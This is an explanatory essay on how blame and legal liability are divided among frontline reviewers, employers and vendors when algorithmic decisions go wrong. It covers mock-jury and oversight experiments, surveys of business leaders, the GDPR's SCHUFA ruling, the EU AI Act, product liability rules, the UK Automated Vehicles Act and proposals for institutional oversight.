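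In the first result, people were willing to blame a machine that had clearly caused the death alone, which suggests that they don't always blame the nearest human. But when human oversight goes wrong, the failure is typically shared, as it was in Tempe, because the algorithm makes an error and the person misses it. The researchers worried that juries would let carmakers off too lightly, and suggested that governments set safety standards instead of leaving them to the courts.

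The verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla* only partly fits this prediction. The jury assigned most of the responsibility to the driver, but it also ordered Tesla to pay heavy punitive damages.

### Mock jurors and the radiologist

A doctor who reads scans with the help of AI can err by following a mistaken AI or by overruling a correct one. Michael Bernstein and colleagues compared how people judge these mistakes in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). They asked 1,334 American adults to imagine themselves as jurors in a malpractice case. In every version of the case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a cancer, and the patient had suffered serious harm. The versions differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found.

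| Version of the case | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Overruling a correct AI raised support for the patient by about 17 percentage points in the brain bleed case and 14 in the cancer case, compared with a radiologist who had worked without AI. Support for the patient was slightly lower when the radiologist followed a mistaken AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance, so the AI's error did not clearly help or hurt the radiologist.

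These judgements give radiologists a reason to follow the AI whenever it reports a problem. If they overrule it and are wrong, a jury may hold the decision against them, whereas following a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary test, which is less likely to end in court. A hospital may want radiologists to use their own judgement, but fear of being sued could push them to override the AI less often.

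Information about the AI's errors helped the radiologist. In the brain bleed case, support for the patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when participants also learned how often the AI raised false alarms. The effect was much smaller in the cancer case. A vendor or hospital that withholds an AI system's error rate may therefore make the radiologist's decision harder to defend.

The mock jurors judged only the radiologist. They could not assign blame to the hospital that bought the AI or the company that built it, so the study can't show whether blame shifted away from either.

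### How responsible overseers feel

People who oversee a system may judge themselves differently. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each one, they had seven seconds to choose a response or reject every option. An AI system had already removed the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving some participants with six options and others with four, two or only one.

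Participants with only one option felt much less responsible for a crash than those with more. The published test statistic implies that the number of options accounted for about 36% of the variation in ranked responsibility ratings, a large effect. Ratings did not differ detectably between participants with two options and those with six. Participants with one option also made the best decisions in the first nine emergencies, when the AI always left the correct action available.

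In the tenth emergency, every action led to a crash, but participants who had been able to choose between actions still felt more responsible. Earlier crashes may partly explain this, because participants with more options had made more mistakes of their own. Even so, the result suggests that the appearance of choice can make people feel responsible for something they could not have stopped. Employers could exploit this by offering a reviewer several options that make no real difference.

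Participants with only one available action felt less responsible, even though they could reject it. Participants rejected every option in under 2% of their decisions. Many approval screens similarly let users accept or refuse a recommendation without offering a better alternative.

The study measured how responsible people felt, not how much others would blame them. A clerk who felt she had no choice could still lose her job. The participants also rated the responsibility of the AI and its developer, but not that of the organisation using the drone. According to the paper's abstract, the AI's rated responsibility stayed the same across the groups, but the results section reports a significant difference.

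### Whom business leaders name

Surveys of business leaders are closer to the workplace, because some of them decide whom to discipline. In 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School asked more than 1,000 managers, executives and owners who should answer for a serious mistake by an AI system. According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, about a quarter named the employee using the system, and similar shares named that employee's manager and the company's risk team. About 10% named the vendor, and about 10% were unsure.

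These answers only partly support the claim that frontline users take the blame. About twice as many people chose the manager or the risk team as chose the employee. The vendor escaped most of the blame, as critics of human oversight would expect, and people who chose the employee's manager were not necessarily blaming the executives who decided to adopt the system.

Most of these companies rely on people to check the AI. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, an article in a Vietnamese newspaper, reports that 48% of the surveyed managers let AI act only after a person approves. Another 35% use it for suggestions or drafts and leave the final decision to a person. The remaining 17% let it act on its own with monitoring or spot checks. Yet Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the study, said that when he asked senior leaders who was responsible for the AI's mistakes, the most common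 answer was that they had never thought about it.

People cannot always approve each output. Entrepreneur describes an American retailer where an employee used AI to automate emails to customers. Because of a mistake in the instructions, the system sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. That is over 50 a minute, too many for anyone to read before they went out. The employee was at fault for the instructions, but a cap on how many emails the system could send without a further check would have reduced the damage. The example comes from an executive at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software and so benefits from concern about such mistakes.

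The way a survey asks about responsibility also affects the result. GWI, a market research company, asked British business leaders who was responsible when a decision based on AI went wrong. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports that 34% chose shared responsibility, 23% the organisation, 22% the AI provider and 20% the employee. The provider's share was about twice that of the vendor in the Wharton survey. The two surveys differed in country, wording and available answers, so neither figure reliably measures how much blame vendors generally receive.

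### From ratings to real penalties

If leaders give reviewers too little time, information or authority, reviewers will miss more of the algorithm's errors. Each missed error is a failure by both the algorithm and the person, and when both failed, participants in Awad's study blamed the machine less than the human. Leaders and vendors could therefore benefit from bad oversight without planning to, because the reviewer's mistake draws attention away from the system's.

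No experiment has yet tested this whole chain. A direct test would describe the same harm to all participants but vary the reviewer's workload and what the leaders knew about the algorithm's errors. Participants would divide the blame among the reviewer, the leaders and the vendor. If they blamed a reviewer with 200 files a day as much as one with 20, that would be strong evidence for Green's claim. If they instead shifted the blame to the leaders who set the quota, that would suggest the public can recognise an unfair set-up when somebody describes it.

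Wiles and colleagues let managers assign accountability to their organisation's leaders. When the drafts came from an AI tool, managers in the full sample assigned 59% of the accountability to themselves, 21% to their team and 14% to the AI, leaving about 6% for leaders and anyone else. But the leaders in this scenario had done nothing obviously wrong, and no error had yet harmed anyone.

Real penalties also depend on many factors these studies leave out. Researchers tell participants who made which mistake, but the public often learns this from the organisation under suspicion, as in Detroit. Participants can also blame whoever seems to be at fault, while a prosecutor needs a law that applies, as the Tempe case showed.

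Trials add lawyers, expert witnesses and discussion among jurors, any of which could weaken or strengthen a first impression. Many disputes never reach a jury because the parties settle.

The largest gap in this research is workplace discipline. None of these experiments measured whom employers dismissed or demoted after an algorithm's error, and the surveys asked leaders who should be held responsible for a mistake, not whom they had punished for one. A manager who says in a survey that managers are responsible may think differently when the mistake happens in their own department, especially if they also write the report on it.

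## Laws and proposals that place responsibility on institutions

Employers decide whom to discipline after an algorithm's error, and none of the laws below changes that. But lawmakers can give leaders and vendors duties of their own, which investigators and courts can enforce, and can settle in advance who pays for any harm. The EU does some of both in its data protection law and its newer AI Act. The UK has passed a law that will protect the person in the driver's seat of a self-driving car from some prosecutions. Green and other scholars want organisations to have to meet stricter conditions before they can rely on human oversight.

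### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene.

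European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by using a token reviewer. The rule is harder to apply when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with that problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment.

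SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said its clients made the actual decisions.

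The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU therefore held that lenders drew "strongly" on the score and that calculating it was itself an automated decision. Had it ruled otherwise, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have had to give one, since it would have decided nothing, and the bank generally would not know how the agency had calculated the score. The court solved this problem of many hands by giving the duty to the company that had the information. As Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, Article 22 now binds the credit agency and not just the lender.

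The judgment is narrower than it may seem because it rests on that finding about what banks did, as an article on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The score would clearly count as a decision if banks refused 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, but it might not if they refused 60, and the court gave no threshold. A bank could lower its refusal rate by having staff approve a few low-scoring applicants at random, which would weaken the legal case against the score without improving any decision. Frequent overrides are therefore a poor test of good oversight in law, as they are in research.

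The CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden without finding that SCHUFA had broken the law. The Wiesbaden court had to decide whether German law validly exempts credit scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons. In a 2025 judgment about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU ruled that a company cannot refuse an explanation just by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

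UnitedHealth defends nH Predict much as SCHUFA defended itself, saying that the algorithm only makes an estimate and that physicians decide. The closest parallel is the case of Frances Walter, whose coverage ended almost exactly when the algorithm had predicted. NaviHealth was then an outside contractor to her insurer, much as SCHUFA is to a bank. Under European law, a court would have asked how often the insurer stopped paying close to the predicted date, whatever the physician's formal role. If it almost always did, Walter could have demanded to know how NaviHealth had arrived at its estimate. Because the estimate used health data, NaviHealth would also have needed her explicit consent or a law that allowed such decisions in the public interest.

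An organisation that violates Article 22 risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and must compensate people for the damage, including distress. It can't avoid paying by blaming its staff. In a 2024 case, the German legal publisher juris had kept sending a man advertising after he objected, and it argued that somebody had failed to follow its instructions. The CJEU held that this was not enough to escape liability. The employer can still discipline the employee.

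Article 22's weakness is that its main safeguard is another human reviewer. If a law permits an automated refusal, the applicant can ask for a person to review it, but that person may also defer to the score. This review is still more likely to correct an error than routine approval, because the applicant chooses to start it and can supply facts the algorithm lacked. In the experiments and agency records, people corrected algorithms best when they had such information.

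### What the AI Act requires of vendors and users

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates "high-risk" systems, whether or not they fully automate a decision. These include many of the systems used for credit, hiring, public benefits and policing. The Act divides duties between the vendor (the "provider") and the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer").

Under Article 14, the vendor must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs and suspend its use if it appears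 to present a serious risk.

The deployer's duty to provide trained overseers is an important addition to the Commission's 2021 draft. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) used that draft as an example of how not to regulate. The draft required vendors to build systems that people could oversee, but it required users only to follow the instruction manual. Nobody had to train overseers, give them authority in the organisation or arrange their shifts so that they were not too tired to do the job. The paper argued that this left nobody really responsible for the person and the machine together. Article 26 now covers training and authority, but it still divides responsibility between two organisations.

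Neither article applies yet. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them days before the deadline. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Once they apply, a vendor or deployer that violates them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so a benefit office or a police force may face no fine.

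The arrest of Angela Lipps shows how these duties could fail to reach the person who uses a result. Under the AI Act, West Fargo, which ran the search, would have been the deployer and would have had to train its overseers, but the detective who misunderstood the result worked for Fargo. The Act has no clear equivalent of the SCHUFA judgment for a result that one police force passes to another.

For some facial recognition systems, Article 14 also requires two qualified people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national law can exempt the police. This requirement might not have helped Lipps either. If the fake ID carried her photo, two careful examiners would have been right to confirm the match, and the Fargo police could still have misunderstood what the match meant.

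Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photos from the internet or CCTV footage. Clearview built its database from photos scraped from the internet, so West Fargo probably could not have used the software lawfully under the Act. This ban would have mattered more because it would have stopped the vendor and the police leaders before a detective could misread a match.

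Article 26 could also make it easier for an organisation to blame the overseer it has named and trained. Crootof and colleagues warned that the draft Act expected so much of the overseer that it might overload that person or even set them up for blame. The training that Uber gave Rafaela Vasquez, the operator of its test car, made her failure to watch the road look worse. A training certificate in the benefit clerk's personnel file could make the clerk's mistakes look worse too.

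Leaving the overseer unnamed would not protect anyone, however, because blame would tend to fall on whoever handled the file last. Under Article 26, an overseer without real authority or support can point to a legal duty that the employer neglected, much as investigators of the Maccabi fan ban could point to the chief constable's duties. But the article does not mention time, so a lawyer for the clerk with 200 files a day would have to persuade a court that the clerk lacks "the necessary support".

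Naming more than one person to oversee the system would also help. Gaube and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight, in which one person checks individual outputs, another watches for patterns of error across many cases and can have the system retrained or redesigned, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. An inquiry into a missed payslip would then also ask why the person watching for patterns had not noticed the error rate. This works only if those people have the time and authority to do their jobs.

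### What an injured person can claim

Fines under the AI Act go to the state. A person harmed by a high-risk system will be able to complain to a regulator and, in many cases, ask the deployer to explain the AI's role in a decision, but the Act gives them no right to compensation. For that, they have to rely on other laws, and which law applies depends on the kind of harm.

The EU has strengthened the legal position of victims of physical harm. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026, explicitly including software. The victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

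The directive also limits how far a vendor can benefit from a user's mistake. If a defect and another person's carelessness together cause an injury, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, although it may be able to recover part of it from that person. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury held the driver 67% responsible for the crash, which reduced the compensation Tesla owed. Under the directive, the victims could have claimed the whole loss from Tesla if they had proved a defect. Tesla would then have had to pursue the driver for his share and bear the risk that he could not pay. However, the directive does not provide for punitive damages, which made up most of the Miami jury's award.

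Vendors can also use contracts to avoid liability. Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that contractual limits on liability distance the companies that create AI products from the harm they cause. It proposes a regulatory scheme that would shift liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it. The directive partly does this by barring manufacturers from using contracts to exclude their liability to an injured person. Kiro's terms make the user responsible for everything the agent does, but such a clause would not defeat a claim by someone injured by defective software.

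Most of the people in the earlier cases would gain nothing from these rules. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not have compensated Walter for her nursing-home bills or an Australian welfare recipient for a false debt. It also does not make an organisation liable merely for using a product badly, so it could not have made Fargo's police pay Lipps.

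In 2022, the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered some of these cases. A victim would still have had to prove that someone was at fault, but a court could often have presumed that the fault led to the AI's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

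A person who wrongly loses a benefit must therefore use national law, or the GDPR if the organisation also violated data protection rules. Compensation claims under national law often require proof that somebody was careless, and the clerk's approval is much easier to find than a leader's decision about staffing. The employer usually has to pay for the clerk's carelessness, so the victim may be compensated. But a court can still find the clerk careless without making any finding about the quota.

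### Immunity for the person in the driver's seat

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects a frontline user most directly. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to intervene. The Act's safety principles must aim for cars that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat, called the *user-in-charge*, can't be convicted of an offence that arises from how it drives, such as speeding or careless driving.

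A company, known as the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for how the car drives and must make sure it continues to meet the standard. Regulators can fine the company, order it to fix a problem or withdraw the authorisation. Hiding safety information or giving false information can be a crime for the company, with a heavier penalty if someone dies or is seriously injured. Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer pays crash victims without waiting for a dispute over fault to be settled, and can then try to recover the money from the company.

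The immunity has limits. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive, have insurance and keep the car roadworthy. The car can also issue a *transition demand*, a signal to take over within a set time. Once that time runs out, the user is legally the driver again, even if they have not touched the wheel.

The Act became law in May 2024, but the authorisation system is not yet in operation, so ordinary motorists cannot rely on the immunity. The government aims to complete the system in the second half of 2027, and planned to allow pilots of self-driving taxi and bus services from spring 2026.

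If Uber had tested its car in Britain under this Act, Vasquez would probably have had no immunity. The car needed someone to watch the road, so it could not have qualified as self-driving, and the person supervising a test car remains responsible as a driver. George McGee, the Tesla driver in the Benavides case, would have been in the same position, because Autopilot requires constant supervision. The Act protects people in cars that need no supervisor but leaves the old rules in place for cars that do, where complacency is most dangerous. However, the Act makes it an offence to market a car that needs supervision in a way that could confuse people into thinking it drives itself, which might deter a company from encouraging drivers like McGee to rely on it too much.

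If a car like Uber's had somehow received authorisation, Herzberg would still have died in Tempe, but the legal result would have been very different. The alarm sounded a fifth of a second before the impact, and no sensible transition period could be that short. Vasquez would therefore have been immune even though she was looking down, and the investigation would have focused on the company.

People who know they can't be prosecuted will almost certainly pay less attention, which is one objection to protecting them. The Act allows for this by requiring the car to be safe without their attention. The threat of prosecution didn't keep Vasquez watching the road, and it would be even less effective on someone in a car that almost never fails. The threat of losing an authorisation may work better on a company, which can change the design of every car it sells.

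The objection is stronger when the car hands over control. At 70 mph, a car travels about 310 metres in ten seconds. Someone who has been reading must put the book down, look up and understand the traffic within that distance, and after ten seconds the law may treat them as the driver. If the company sets the transition period too short, it can create a new moral crumple zone at the end of it. Crootof and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which Tesla's system hands control to the driver milliseconds before a crash. Regulators would need to test the transition period on people who are bored, absorbed in a film or half asleep, because almost any period would look long enough if tested on alert volunteers.

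### Saying what the human is for

The British approach works because the law states the user-in-charge's duties, which do not include watching the road. Most oversight rules are vaguer. Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers often add a person to fix an algorithm's weaknesses without considering the new problems the combination creates. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A person and a machine together may have the weaknesses of both, as well as the combined strengths that the lists imply.

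Michigan's unemployment agency shows that human review alone is not enough to prevent false accusations. Its MIDAS system accused people of benefit fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often didn't check, and began to take their wages and tax refunds if they didn't reply. Nobody at the agency had to look at the case. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. If the two groups of cases were similar, review greatly reduced the error rate. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud, but at a 44% error rate many findings would still be wrong.

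Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state the human's purpose whenever they require one. They identify nine possible roles, including correcting errors, taking over when the machine breaks down, giving reasons for a decision, slowing the process down and preserving a job. Another is to be accountable, which they think can be fair if the person has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. Without these, the person is what Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for decisions made elsewhere.

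A regulator could test a company's account of why it has a person overseeing an algorithm. Few companies would admit that the person is there to absorb liability, and most would say that the person corrects errors. The regulator could then check whether that person is able to change the result. If the person's role were only to explain decisions, they would need to understand how the system reached them. Crootof and colleagues suggest lighter scrutiny for companies that define the role well, and fines or a presumption of bad faith for those that refuse to define it or misdescribe it.

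They also want regulators to consider the design of the machine, the training and the organisation, as well as the individual overseer. Before prescribing opioids, doctors in many US states must consult an algorithm that scores the patient's risk. The company behind it insists that the score does not replace the doctor's judgment, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. Like the case managers at NaviHealth, these doctors are formally allowed to disagree with the algorithm but have a strong reason not to.

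American regulators already follow the broader approach in some industries. Rail rules require designers of automatic train-control systems to warn operators early enough to act and to tell them what the automation is doing and why. After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear regulators began requiring control rooms to reflect the latest research on how people use machines, and their guidelines now run to 563 pages. Makers of certain medical devices must test whether the intended users can operate them effectively. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that such heavy regulation may be harder to justify where a failure would not kill or injure anyone.

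Rail companies must also write down their assumptions about how people will perform, so that somebody can later compare them with what happens in service. Under the same rule, when Uber removed the second employee from its test cars, it would have had to record its assumption that one operator could watch the road alone for a whole shift. Each operator it caught using a phone would then have been evidence against that assumption, on record before the crash. Vasquez might still have been prosecuted, but a prosecutor would have found it much harder to conclude that there was no basis for a case against the company.

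### Green's two stages

Rail regulators check assumptions about people throughout a system's life. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, proposes that a public agency prove such assumptions before it starts using an algorithm. He calls this institutional oversight, and it would apply to important government decisions. The agency would first justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject it.

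The agency's written justification must explain why it should use an algorithm at all. Green would forbid some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the software is. For other uses, whether an algorithm is appropriate depends on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision requires, meaning judgment about an individual's circumstances that can't be reduced to a rule in advance.

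| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

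If a person and an algorithm are to work together, the agency must also show that the person can do the job. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public to find the obvious problems, followed by tests with the staff who will use the system. The agency should adopt it only if the tests suggest that it improves decisions and that staff can oversee it, and must plan how to monitor both afterwards. None of the 41 policies he surveyed required testing people and the algorithm together before use. The AI Act comes closer. Before using a high-risk system, public bodies will have to assess its effect on people's rights and describe their plans for human oversight, though they won't have to prove that the oversight works.

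Green would base the approval process on existing procedures. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the city council discusses it in public before voting. State and federal agencies could use the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes its plan, invites comments and explains how the final version responds to them. Courts can review whether the agency took the comments seriously.

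Robodebt would have struggled to pass the first stage. The department could have taken 200 old files for which it had payslips, recalculated the debts by averaging, and counted how many were wrong. Suppose that 30% of averaged debts were false, an invented but cautious figure. The department would have found about 60 false debts, and very likely no fewer than 40. It would also have had to explain in writing why averaging was lawful, and publishing that explanation would have let outside lawyers check it. In the real scheme, the public could not see the misleading advice given to Cabinet.

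Green is less specific about what happens when an approved system fails, and he does not propose compensation for victims or penalties for leaders. He expects the written justification to lead people to ask why leaders adopted the system before they ask why an employee missed an error. Frontline users would still have some accountability, but less if the agency should not have been using the algorithm or could not reasonably expect people to oversee it. His proposal covers only government, so it would not have applied to UnitedHealth, Uber or Amazon.

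Requiring evidence before a tool is adopted could keep useful tools out of use. Researchers learned that Allegheny County's screeners could catch errors because a glitch occurred while the county was already using its algorithm. A strict rule might have stopped the county from adopting it, and researchers would not have had that evidence. Human decisions made without an algorithm are rarely tested either, and some are very bad, so people can also lose their homes or their liberty when a useful tool is delayed.

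The agency can reduce these drawbacks. It could let the algorithm score cases for a few months without showing staff the results, and compare its recommendations with their decisions. It could then give the scores to a random half of the staff and see whether their decisions improved. This trial would count as evidence and would expose fewer people to a bad system than a full launch. Green also limits the requirement to high-stakes decisions, where false accusations or lost benefits can do more damage than a delay of several months.

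Public approval is the weaker half of the proposal. Few residents will read a technical report, a council may trust whatever the police chief tells it, and Green himself calls robust public participation an open challenge. People may also knowingly approve a system that he considers unacceptable. Detroit's city council voted to renew the contract for the facial recognition software in September 2020, three months after the case of Robert Williams became public. Australian voters might well have supported a scheme that promised to recover billions from people who had supposedly cheated the welfare system.

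A public vote changes who has to defend the system. Green reports that the companies behind Detroit's software blamed the wrongful arrest on how people had used it. The police chief did the same on television in 2021, and said that the detective and his commanding officer had been disciplined. Council members who have publicly voted for a system after reading about its error rate can't as easily deny responsibility for its failures. For the vote to be more than a formality, the council would need to see the test results, be free to reject the system, and vote again once it knows how the system has performed. The weekly reports that Detroit's police now make on their searches would inform such a vote.
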